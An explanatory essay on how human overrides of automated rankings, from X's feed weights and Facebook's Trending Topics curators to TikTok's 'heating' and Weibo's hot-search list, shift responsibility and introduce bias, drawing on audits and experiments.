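# How human override of automated ranking shifts responsibility and introduces new biases

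## Automated rankings and the ways people can override them

An automated ranking system scores the items in a collection and then orders or filters them by score. Facebook's News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage all work this way. Outside the media, a child-welfare office may score incoming calls by the predicted risk to the child, and a court may score defendants by the predicted chance that they will miss a hearing. People often override such systems, meaning that they change what the system has ranked, recommended or decided. For example, an editor may pin a story to the top of a page, a moderator may restore a post that a filter took down, or a call screener may send out a caseworker despite a low score.

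Software can rank more material than any staff could read, and overrides let people correct its mistakes. But anyone who can correct a ranking can also distort it, and a reader who sees only the final list cannot tell which has happened.

### From candidates to a screen

Most platforms keep their ranking code secret. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, used company posts, papers by platform employees and leaked documents to reconstruct a pipeline that the large services share. X, formerly Twitter, is an exception because it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023 and has released newer versions since, so outsiders can quantify many of the steps.

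Running a platform's best model on every post for every reader would take too much computation, so the pipeline starts with a simpler search that collects a smaller pool of candidates. The typical platform that Thorburn and colleagues describe narrows the pool to about 500 items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline, reports about 1,700 for X. Some of those posts come from accounts the reader follows and the rest from accounts they don't.

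Next, machine-learning models predict how this particular reader would react to each candidate: the probability of a like, a reply, a share, a report and so on. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

A weight is the number of points the platform gives to one kind of reaction, and it is negative for reactions such as blocking the author. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a distinction that matters for override. Predicting reactions is forecasting, whereas setting the weights is a judgment by the platform. Anyone with the data can check a forecast against what the reader does, but there is no such check for the claim that a reply is worth ten likes.

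Suppose X's models predict that a reader has a 0.30 chance of liking a joke and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, and a 0.10 chance of liking a post about tax and a 0.02 chance of replying to that. X's 2023 weights included 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. The joke then scores 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 and the tax post scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, so the tax post ranks first. The weights X published in August 2026 left the like at 0.5 but, as Li and Gao note, cut the reply to 5.0. The joke now scores 0.20 and the tax post 0.15, so the joke ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changed because someone at X decided that replies should count for less.

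The weights multiply probabilities, which people who quote them often miss. X's code gives a report a weight of −234, and a claim spread from this that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the claim is wrong because the formula lowers a post's score according to the model's estimate of how likely a given reader is to report it, and doesn't count reports already made. Platform employees typically choose the weights using A/B tests (trials that show two versions to random groups of users), surveys and their own qualitative judgment, according to *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023).

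The system then sorts posts by score, with corrections because one topic or author could otherwise fill the list. On X, according to JOPR's reading, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and X runs them both before and after ranking. In the 2026 code, 50 posts remain after ranking and the reader gets 35, which leaves spares to replace posts removed by the final visibility checks. Finally, the system mixes in advertisements and suggestions and displays the result.

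### What a position is worth

An item's exposure is the share of viewers' attention it receives because of its position. A common approximation, taken from a standard measure of search quality, is

exposure = 1 / log2(1 + rank)

This gives rank 1 a value of 1.00, rank 2 a value of 0.63 and rank 10 a value of 0.29. In a list of ten, the first item gets about 22 per cent of all attention and the last gets 6 per cent. Promoting one item always demotes others, and the losses are very unequal. If an editor pins the tenth item to the top, its exposure rises from 0.29 to 1.00, and the whole gain comes from the other nine, which each drop one place. Just over half of the loss falls on the item that was first, while the item that drops from ninth to tenth loses very little.

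The formula is a convenient approximation, and real readers vary. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through the ten positions, and asked them to pick one to three posts to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40 per cent. The formula gives those lower places about a third of the first one's exposure on average, which is a steeper fall. However, odds of selection and share of attention are different measures, and participants saw a static page of ten posts, whereas a real feed invites people to stop scrolling. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice, and position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Someone who moves an item up the list therefore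 gets it more attention, apparently without changing readers' opinions of it or making them aware of the cause.

### The people already inside the ranking

People shape an automated ranking before anyone overrides it, so the ranking is not neutral to begin with. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies media and technology, made this argument in a 2016 post for the Social Media Collective, a research group's blog, during the controversy over Facebook's Trending Topics. He listed two dozen decisions that people must make before a "trending" feature can exist. Some concern the count, such as whether to include private posts, whether "now" means a minute or a day, which past period serves as the baseline, when two hashtags are really one topic, and whether advertisers' posts get extra weight. Others concern which topics to drop as too obscene or too generic. People must also decide whether to show one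 list or several categories, whether the list is national or regional, and whether it is personalized or the same for everyone. Finally, they must decide who can say that a list has gone wrong, and whether staff should rebalance a list that happens to be all sport or insert an important story that nobody is discussing.

Gillespie concluded that algorithms are "full of people", and that believing otherwise lets engineers, executives and regulators avoid responsibility. He is right that people shape the list, so "the algorithm did it" is not a defence. But overriding a ranking still differs from designing one. A designer who sets the length of "now" to one hour does not know which stories will benefit, while an editor who deletes a story knows exactly which one is affected. A general rule looks fair in large part because its designer does not know who will benefit, and someone who acts after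 seeing the output does know.

The contrast fades when people keep adjusting the rules in response to the results. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with an AI model, reports in *X AI Algorithm Update* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" click was −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes were exactly ten per cent each and the last was five, which suggests that someone chose them by hand. Whether they were routine tuning or an override of what the feed had been showing people depends on the reasons for them, which the code does not include.

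### Kinds of override

People can override an automated ranking at nearly every stage of the pipeline. These overrides differ most in how many items they affect. An item-level override changes one item, while a rule-level override changes the weights, lists or thresholds and so affects many.

| Stage | Change to one item | Change to a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting candidates | Adding a story that the system missed | Blacklisting a website or a word |
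| Scoring | Boosting or demoting one post | Changing a weight, or multiplying the scores of a class of accounts |
| Sorting | Pinning a story in first place | Limiting how many posts by one author can appear near the top |
| Filtering | Removing a post, or restoring one | Moving a threshold, or exempting an account |
| Display | Rewriting a headline | Changing the number of places on the list |

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In what they call real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report. In systemic oversight, a person recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system after watching it over many cases.

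Exempting an account is a rule change, though it can feel like a single favour, because it puts a name or a category on a list and every later post from that account benefits. By Mick's reading, X's labels for reply spam skip accounts above a certain size. Paid status has worked in a similar way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reported that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Other rule changes favour a relationship, such as the July 2026 change covered in Moon's (2026) *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

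An item-level override can usually be traced to a person and a time, so someone can ask about it afterwards. A rule-level change has the advantage of treating like cases alike, but it is harder to see and easier to aim at a single target than it looks. An editor who wants one outlet off a news list can delete its stories one at a time, or set a minimum number of daily articles that the outlet happens to miss. Outsiders will struggle to spot the second method. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's running code depended on a model, service, label list or setting missing from the released code. One component marks down posts from accounts the reader does not follow. The published default is 0.75, but the live system can replace it with another value, so people reading the code can tell that X applies a discount but not how large it is.

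X has become somewhat more transparent since the version they audited. In August 2026 it published the code that affects a post's visibility in the feed and began testing a tool that shows people the labels limiting their own posts. The trade site Social Media Today reported that the test covered a random group of accounts at least a year old. It also noted that X's 2023 code release was incomplete and that X then failed to update it.

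Outsiders have nothing to notice when staff override a ranking before publication, for example by striking a topic from a list. After publication, the author of a removed post can complain and readers may have a copy, but restoring the post often does less good by then. X's 2025 code contains a filter that removes posts older than 48 hours, so a wrongly deleted post that a moderator restores on the third day has lost most of its audience.

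### Discretion, and where it can hide

Discretion is a person's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules allow. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Whoever has discretion should also be accountable for how they use it, but automated ranking gives both people and organisations ways to separate the two.

Some mistakes in handling automated outputs are unintentional. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an output even when it is the better guide. Because of these two tendencies, the override rate, meaning the share of automated outputs that people change, is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of two per cent could result from an excellent system or from a reviewer who has stopped reading the outputs. It would be more useful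 to know how many overrides were corrective, replacing a wrong output with a right one.

Other failures are more convenient for those involved. One is laundering discretion, which means presenting a person's choice as the result of a neutral procedure. A person can hide behind the system, as when an editor drops a story and calls the remaining list "what people are talking about", or an official who has already made up their mind cites the score. An organisation can also hide behind a person. It sets the thresholds, the workload and the time allowed for each case, then points to the final reviewer as proof that a human decided. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Experiments on blame test how well either tactic works on the public.

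Overriding an automated ranking becomes laundering when people conceal the override and so pass off their own choice as the work of a neutral procedure. A newspaper that marks a story "editor's choice" is not laundering, because it has used its discretion openly and can answer for it. Laundering can improve the result. For example, staff who quietly remove a hoax from a list of popular topics have probably improved the list, but they have misdescribed it to its readers. Whether human override improves outcomes is therefore a separate question from whether it mainly lets people and organisations disguise their own choices.

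### Why the evidence comes from courts and child welfare

The first part is very hard to answer for rankings, because a ranking has no agreed right answer to check an override against. Gillespie's list includes the question of what a trends list is "being judged against", and he suggests other measures of Facebook activity, Twitter or the major news sites as possible answers without settling on any. The system's own score cannot show whether an editor was wrong to move a high-scoring post down. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that ranking by predicted engagement may or may not serve the people affected, and a Stanford-led study of X, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the feed treats outrage as if it were interest. Overrides are a little easier to check in content moderation, which has written rules, but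 the usual check on one reviewer's reading of a rule is another reviewer's reading.

The best measurements of override come from bail and child-welfare decisions, because researchers can compare the score, the override and the outcome, such as whether a released defendant came to court or whether a family whose case the screener closed came to the agency's notice again. However, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, and an arrest record reflects where the police were looking as well as what the person did. The findings also carry over only partly to feeds and front pages, because a judge can release one defendant without detaining another, whereas an editor who moves one story up moves others down.

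## Adding, boosting and removing items in trending lists

A trending list shows the topics that many people on a platform have recently begun to post about or search for. It has a fixed number of places, so when staff add an item, another one drops off. The exposure formula given earlier shows how much this matters. If an editor pins a story from outside a list of ten in first place, every other story moves down by one:

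| Story's original place | Share of exposure before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the list | 0% | 22.0% | new |
| 1st | 22.0% | 13.9% | −37% |
| 2nd | 13.9% | 11.0% | −21% |
| 3rd | 11.0% | 9.5% | −14% |
| 9th | 6.6% | 6.4% | −4% |
| 10th | 6.4% | 0% | −100% |

The stories that were first and tenth together account for about two-thirds of the loss. Whoever posted the tenth story is unlikely to suspect that an editor was involved, because topics drop off such lists all the time.

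If an editor deletes the top story from a trending list, the second story's exposure rises by 58 per cent and the eleventh story joins the list. So an editor who removes a hoax also promotes other stories, usually without meaning to.

Newspaper readers expect an editor to have chosen the front page, but the word "trending" implies that other people's behaviour produced the list. Facebook's Trending Topics is the best-known case of staff changing such a list by hand.

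### How Facebook's curators worked

Facebook introduced Trending Topics in 2014 as a box beside the News Feed, mainly for people using the site in English. Justin Osofsky, a Facebook vice-president, published the company's step-by-step account, *Information About Trending Topics*, in May 2016, while Facebook was defending the list against charges of political bias.

The process began with software that looked for topics with many mentions and a sharp recent rise in mentions. A second program read feeds from a set of news sites, so a breaking story could enter the queue before many Facebook users had mentioned it.

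Contractors, whom the company called news curators, then reviewed the queue. They first checked whether each topic referred to a current event. For example, #lunch spikes every day at lunchtime without being news. Osofsky wrote that reviewers rejected about 40 per cent of the queue, and gave "braised", "DVD" and "#weekend" as recent examples. That is a high override rate, although most of his examples needed little judgment. A rejected topic usually stayed out for 24 hours, then returned for a second review if the software was still detecting it.

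For each topic they accepted, the curators chose a category and wrote a short description. Reports from at least three outlets on a list of more than 1,000 had to support the description. The curators also compared the topic with the coverage of ten leading news organizations. MPR News' *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works* names CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and The New York Times among the ten, and the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reveals its trending topics are curated by humans* includes BuzzFeed. If most or all of the ten were covering the topic as major breaking news, the curator gave it an importance level that could make it more likely to appear. Software then arranged the approved topics for each user, taking account of importance, location and the pages the user had liked.

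A curator who rejected a topic was making an item-level override. The lists of outlets were rules that replaced much of the curators' discretion. Curators had little freedom in deciding whether most of ten named sites were covering a story, but someone at Facebook had been free to choose the ten. Because of that choice, a list that was supposed to reflect conversation on Facebook partly reflected the news judgment of ten newsrooms.

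Curators could also add topics, which Facebook called "injecting". Osofsky described this as a way to correct labels. When a hurricane hit Cabo San Lucas, for example, the software might offer "Baja" and "Cabo" as topics, and a curator could substitute "#Odile", the storm's name. Former curators, whose accounts are summarized in ITPro's *Facebook overhauls Trending Topics in wake of bias claims*, said they used injecting more broadly, to add stories that seemed important but that users were not reading, including the Charlie Hebdo attacks and the Black Lives Matter movement. One recalled that "we would get yelled at" when a story was all over Twitter but missing from Facebook.

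Replacing "Cabo" with "#Odile" makes the list clearer, and the list still accurately shows what people are discussing. But adding a story that few people are discussing to a list headed "trending" passes off an editor's choice as public interest, even if the story deserves attention.

### The allegation of political bias

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by anonymous former curators that the team had kept conservative topics off the list. Several curators had described adding and discarding stories, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the evidence of political suppression came from one anonymous person with self-described conservative leanings. This curator recalled coming on shift to find that popular conservative topics were not trending, and suggested that a colleague had either not recognized the topic or been biased. Only bias would be deliberate suppression,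 but ignorance could skew the list just as badly if most of the team followed the same kind of news.

Facebook at first denied the allegations, and Tom Stocky, its vice-president of search, wrote that "we do not insert stories artificially into trending topics". Three days later, after The Guardian had obtained a similar internal document, the company released 28 pages of guidelines that covered injecting and "blacklisting" topics. Gizmodo pointed out that, by the company's own statement, some topics on the list were not trending on Facebook.

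Facebook then renamed the tools, changing "blacklist" to "revisit" and "injection" to "topic correction". Osofsky had originally written that blacklisting "is not used" to suppress topics from a particular perspective, but in his update he changed this to "may not be used". This replaced a claim about what curators did, which Facebook was still investigating, with a statement of what they were allowed to do.

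After John Thune, a Republican senator, wrote to Facebook demanding an explanation, the company reported the results of its investigation on 23 May. According to Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016), Facebook found that its staff had approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates, and it could not substantiate any claim of politically motivated suppression. Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, was more guarded in a letter to Thune quoted by ITPro, writing that the company "could not exclude the possibility of isolated improper actions or unintentional bias".

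Equal approval rates for conservative and liberal topics do not rule out bias. If a queue held 100 conservative topics, 70 of them real news events, and 100 liberal topics, 60 of them real, curators who approved 60 from each side would have identical approval rates. Yet they would have rejected at least ten real conservative stories and perhaps no real liberal ones. With the numbers swapped, the same rates would hide a bias against liberal topics. To rule this out, someone would have to judge a sample of the rejected topics without knowing what the curators had decided, and the news reports of the investigation mention no such check. Approval rates also leave out topics that the software never put in the queue.

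Facebook changed the process anyway. It gave the team more training and closer supervision, and it dropped the ten-outlet test, the list of 1,000 outlets and the news feeds. Dropping the lists addressed the complaint that Facebook favoured big news organizations. But it was an odd remedy for suspected bias among curators, because the lists had limited their use of their own judgment.

### The list after the curators left

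On 26 August 2016 Facebook dismissed the editorial team. The Atlantic, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*, put the number at 26 (19 curators and seven copy editors). Facebook's announcement, *Search FYI*, said that writing summaries by hand made it hard to cover more topics and countries, and that the team would now make "fewer individual decisions about topics". After the change, users saw a short topic name and the number of people discussing it, and software chose the article to feature.

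Within three days of Facebook removing its human editors, its trending list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The topic trended from Sunday evening to Monday morning, and the article drew 200,000 likes. A Washington Post report, reprinted as Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, found that the site endingthefed.com had copied the story from a blog post, which had copied it from a third site. The only news source behind all three was a Vanity Fair article about Fox's efforts to keep Kelly.

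Some staff remained after others had left, so the failure was not the software's alone. AP's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* reported that staff would continue to screen the topics that the software chose. In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Facebook apologises for promoting fake Megan Kelly article*, Osofsky said of the Kelly topic that "the Trending review team accepted it thinking it was a real-world topic", then looked again and removed it as a hoax.

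The bigger change was in the reviewers' instructions. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, the old team had to verify topics independently, such as by checking other news sources. The engineers who replaced them were told to accept any topic linked to at least three recent articles from any source, or to one recent article with five related posts. Three sites copying one another could pass that test, and three had copied one another in the Kelly case. The guidelines Facebook released in May would have required three outlets on its approved list to back up the description.

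The Post then logged every story that trended on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five stories that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate. They included a satirical article about the Buffalo Bills football team and a tabloid story that called the September 11 attacks a controlled demolition. The Post warned that it had probably missed some hoaxes, since it watched only four personalized lists during the day. It gave no comparable count for the months when the curators were in charge, so its audit does not show how much the new rule increased the number of false stories.

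The case is therefore good evidence that checking topics against reliable reporting keeps hoaxes out, but poor evidence about political bias. To measure the curators' bias, someone would have needed to compare the software's list with the curators' edited version for many users over many weeks. Outsiders never had the data to do this. A Facebook tool called Signal did show popular topics before and after approval, and the Post called the unapproved list "an indecipherable sea of place names, sports teams and conspiracies". But the curators had gone by then, and the Post did not count the topics the new reviewers removed.

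Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won't Solve Facebook's Bias Problem*, gives an example of how little anyone could infer from Trending Topics about why a story was missing. After the 2014 shooting of a black man in Ferguson, Missouri, most users saw nothing about it there and saw the Ice Bucket Challenge instead. Perhaps few people were sharing news about Ferguson, or perhaps the News Feed was hiding posts about it, so fewer people saw and shared them. A curator's rejection would have looked the same to users.

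### TikTok's heating button

Facebook's curators decided which topics could appear, while TikTok's staff have been able to decide how many people see a video. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed the practice, which employees called "heating". According to Deseret News, the report drew on internal documents and six current and former employees. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* describes how an employee enters the number of views a video should get and the system makes sure it gets them.

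Pinning sets an item's position, but readers still decide whether to open it. With heating, an employee chooses the size of a video's audience. A video's view count is normally some guide to its appeal, because people's reactions influence how widely it is shown, but a heated video's count partly reflects the employee's choice. Forbes's sources said that staff used heating to attract influencers and brands, who were more eager to work with TikTok when they saw high view counts.

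An internal TikTok document said that heated videos accounted for around 1 to 2 per cent of total daily video views. A TikTok spokesperson told Forbes that promoted content was about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds, the personalized streams that TikTok shows its users. The spokesperson's figure is 500 to 1,000 times smaller, but the two can both be true, because the spokesperson's figure appears to count videos, while the internal one counts views. Suppose people watch a million different videos in a day, for a billion views in all. Then 0.002 per cent of the videos is 20. If those 20 take 1.5 per cent of the views, they get 15 million, or 750,000 each, compared with an average of 1,000 per video. The share of views is a much better measure of how much attention the staff are directing.

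The figures may not be comparable. The spokesperson gave the 0.002 per cent while describing who could approve promotion in the United States, and the internal figure may cover other countries or another period. "Videos in For You feeds" could also refer to every showing of a video, in which case the figures would conflict.

The spokesperson said that only a few people could approve promotion in the US. However, TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, which summarizes the Forbes report, says that employees and contractors of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had a say in what to promote. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own accounts or those of spouses and other people they knew, and one of these videos got more than 3 million views. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a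 first step".

### A boost tested against a control group

The Forbes report established that staff boosted videos, but not what the boosts did to viewers. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, were able to measure this because a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users had tried out a boost as an experiment. For about a week in spring 2022, it promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform chose 10 per cent of its users at random and changed their ranking between 1 and 5 a.m.:

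score of a sleep clip = usual personalized score + b

The platform set the constant b and did not tell the researchers its value. The extra points made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it a place, and they stopped for each user once one clip had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.48 per cent of the treated group received at least one clip, compared with 2.26 per cent of the control group. Among users who stayed off the app during those hours all week, the rates were almost equal, at 1.87 and 1.78 per cent, so the boost worked only during the intended hours.

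The clips had the opposite of their intended effect, raising treated users' late-night use of the app by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system learning from viewers' reactions that it had been showing some of them too little celebrity content.

Without the control group, the platform could have called the campaign a success by counting how many people saw a message about sleep. Luo and colleagues describe boosting as routine in the industry for influencer partnerships, sponsored videos and political messages, and say that platforms mostly judge it by narrow, short-term measures.

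### Finding intervention from outside

Most outsiders can see only the published list and have neither internal documents nor a control group. *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (Cui and Kertész, 2022) shows how much can be learned from the list alone. It studies Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, whose Hot Search List ranks about 50 hashtags by an index of search volume and other activity. Cui and Kertész recorded the list every five minutes from 22 May to 29 September 2020, except for one week in June when China's internet regulator suspended it to punish Weibo for interfering with online communication. They removed the advertisements, renumbered the remaining hashtags and kept the top 48.

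This gave a trajectory for each hashtag, meaning its rank at every reading from when it entered the list until it left. Almost no new hashtags appeared between midnight and 7 a.m. each day, and the flow stopped and restarted abruptly, whereas user activity changes more gradually. Staff shifts would explain this pattern better than automated ranking would.

The stronger evidence came from rank diversity, the number of different hashtags that occupy a given rank over a period. The top hashtag usually has a big lead, so it is replaced least often. Further down, the gaps are smaller and more hashtags occupy each rank, so diversity should change smoothly from one rank to the next. On Weibo it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33, which suggests that something was keeping certain hashtags there.

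To test this, Cui and Kertész first simulated a ranking without any intervention. They gave 500 items random starting scores, then repeatedly picked one at random, added a point to its score and updated the order. Diversity in the top 48 varied smoothly. They then added an "anchor" at a chosen rank. The item there could climb only by beating the one above it by a set margin, and an item below could replace it only by beating it by the same margin. Diversity now dipped deeply at the anchored rank, much like the dips in Weibo's data.

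This kind of anchor stops a hashtag from rising as well as from falling. The exposure formula gives rank 33 about a fifth of the attention of first place. A platform could therefore use an anchor to keep a dull story in view, or to leave a sensitive one on the list while limiting its audience.

International topics were over-represented at some of the anchored ranks. Most hashtags drift down and leave from near the bottom of the list, but 177 left directly from rank 33. Of these, 138, or 78 per cent, concerned places outside mainland China, and most of those were about international politics, such as the UK's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong. In six samples of 100 hashtags drawn from the different types of trajectory, international topics made up only 8 to 12 per cent. Cui and Kertész also found that, among hashtags that had stayed at one rank for more than two hours, international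 topics were more common at ranks 8, 28 and 33 than at six ordinary ranks, but not at rank 16.

Cui and Kertész acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish Weibo's own actions from those of bots or paid posters, though they think the platform is the more likely source because outsiders would struggle to hold a hashtag at one exact rank. They say the motive is unknown, but mention commercial influence and a government campaign for positive content as possibilities. Chinese rules that took effect after they collected their data require platforms to be able to intervene manually in trending lists, so similar traces today might reflect compliance.

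The simulation shows that anchoring would produce the dips, but not that an editor did the anchoring, since code that reserves certain ranks for certain topics could have the same result. Weibo published a formula for its rankings only in August 2021, so the formula may not describe the list that Cui and Kertész recorded.

Researchers have had a better point of comparison on X, because users can also read posts in chronological order. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the two versions of participants' feeds in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The ranked feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts, largely because it gave Musk's posts disproportionately more exposure than the chronological feed did. Right-leaning accounts also gained more than left-leaning and neutral ones, whether the participant was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.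 This is close to the comparison that nobody outside Facebook could make for Trending Topics. However, the difference between the feeds includes everything the ranking does, and Musk's posts attract so many reactions that ordinary scoring would lift them even if nobody had intervened.

Fortune (2024) tried to separate these explanations with test accounts. After one account clicked "not interested in Elon Musk", the number of his posts in its feed more than doubled. Two former Twitter employees told the magazine there was effectively "no chance" that the system was selecting so many posts by one person organically. They knew how the company had designed the feed, but X may have changed it since they left. The code that X later published would settle the question only if it included the live settings, and Bekavac and Mayer found that some were missing.

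## Editors and algorithms on news pages

The studies of Weibo and X had to infer human intervention from the finished list, whereas a news publisher knows which stories its editors chose. For *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) randomly replaced some of the editors' choices at a German publisher with stories that software chose for each reader. They report that the software's choices drew more clicks on average, but that the editors' choices did better when the software knew little about the reader.

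### One place on a German homepage

The outlet had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising. Its homepage listed about 80 articles in an order that an editor set for everyone. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe the design in an earlier working paper with the same title. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the page. One kept the editor's order. The other kept the editor's first three articles in place, and an algorithm filled the fourth place with the remaining article the reader seemed most likely to click. The algorithm's typical pick came from ten places further down.

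Usually a person overrides software, but here software replaced a person's decision, and only in one position. Editors still chose all 80 articles, so even the algorithm's version was partly their work.

The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. For each of several hundred categories of article, it estimated how likely the reader was to click, using the reader's own past clicks and what other people were reading at the time. It then chose an article from the category with the highest estimate. For first-time visitors, it used only other people's clicks.

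Across all visits, the algorithm's picks drew about 1 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's. But when Claussen and colleagues compared the same reader's visits to each version, the algorithm's picks drew about 4 per cent more. One likely reason for the difference is that about a fifth of the sample visited only once. These readers count in the first calculation but can't contribute to the second, so the finding that the algorithm did better on average applies to people who come back.

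The editor did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about five. By 50 visits the algorithm's picks drew 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editor's, and further visits added little. The algorithm also needed recent data. For six days in January 2018 a coding mistake stopped it from loading readers' latest clicks, and its picks fell 11 per cent behind the editor's.

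The editor also did better than the algorithm when the news was surprising. On days of unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks, readers clicked less often on politics stories in the fourth place if the algorithm had chosen them. The same happened with sports stories around German gold medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics. The algorithm updated its predictions once a day from past clicks, whereas an editor can see that a story matters before anyone has clicked on it. More experienced editors did better than less experienced ones, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023).

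Peukert and colleagues calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. Presumably this means keeping the editor's order for the readers and days that the algorithm predicts badly. They computed this upper limit from the data, since the experiment did not test a page that worked this way. Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the order of the whole page would bring in only about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with about $7,200 to employ a data scientist. That assumes every position would gain as much as the fourth did.

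Random assignment makes the main result solid, but the finer comparisons are less certain. The trial registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), dates from June 2019, more than a year after the experiment ended, so it cannot show which analyses were planned in advance. The algorithm is also old and had little information about an article beyond its category. A newer system that can process the text might do better with breaking news.

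### What a click leaves out

The algorithm was optimized only for clicks and also judged by them, which gave it an advantage over an editor with other goals. Claussen and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the outlet lives on advertising, its editors watch traffic closely, and they mostly fill the homepage with the kinds of stories people click. They concede that the experiment would overstate what the algorithm adds if an editor did not care about clicks at all.

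A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not that the story was true or important, or even that the person read it. Facebook's false story about Megyn Kelly would have scored very well on clicks. Conversely, a reader who sees the headline "Coalition talks collapse" and scrolls on has learned the main fact without clicking. An editor may also follow three political stories with a scientific one for balance, and clicks on the fourth story don't measure that balance.

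The experiment measured one other effect, on the range of subjects people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this range with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. A reader's score is the sum of the squares of each subject's percentage share of their clicks. Someone who reads only sport scores 100² = 10,000, and someone who divides their clicks equally between sport and politics scores 50² + 50² = 5,000.

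The average score was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised it by 6 per cent. For a reader with only two subjects, that is roughly equivalent to the favourite's share of clicks rising from 85 to 88 per cent. The narrowing was greater among people who already read narrowly, and it grew as they returned to the site. The average is high partly because anyone who clicked only once automatically scores 10,000.

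Claussen and colleagues also ran an online test with 1,413 German internet users to see whether people clicked on a story because it seemed to have been picked for them. They labelled a randomly chosen story "Recommended for you" or as the editor's choice, or gave it no label. The labels made no difference to clicks. The setting was artificial and the news was a year old, but the result suggests that a publisher could tell readers who or what chose a story without losing clicks.

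### Two lists in Apple News

Researchers could compare human and automated selection on Apple News without the company's help, because the app had a section of each kind. Apple's editors picked five Top Stories from the 100 to 200 that publishers pitched each day, while an algorithm filled the Trending Stories section. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) first checked whether everyone saw the same trending list. They set a simulated iPhone's location to each of the 50 US state capitals and found no differences. They also paid people to send screenshots taken at set times, and the 83 usable ones matched the control list apart from short delays in updating. They could therefore use one simulated phone to track the trending list for all users.

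They then recorded both sections for 62 days, from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share of the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share of the three most common | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Evenness of sources | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Average time a story stayed up | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

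The evenness figure is the Shannon equitability index:

evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln S

where p is each source's share of the stories and S is the number of sources. It is 1 when every source has an equal share. With two sources, a 90:10 split gives 0.47. The two sections used about the same number of sources, so the difference lies in how heavily the algorithm relied on a few of them.

The two sections also covered different subjects. The phrases that most distinguished the trending headlines included "Kate Middleton", "found dead" and "Florida man", while those that most distinguished the editors' section included "Affordable Care Act", "border wall" and "Brexit deal". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, appeared in 12 trending headlines and none of the editors'. The editors also used regional papers such as The Miami Herald when they suited the story.

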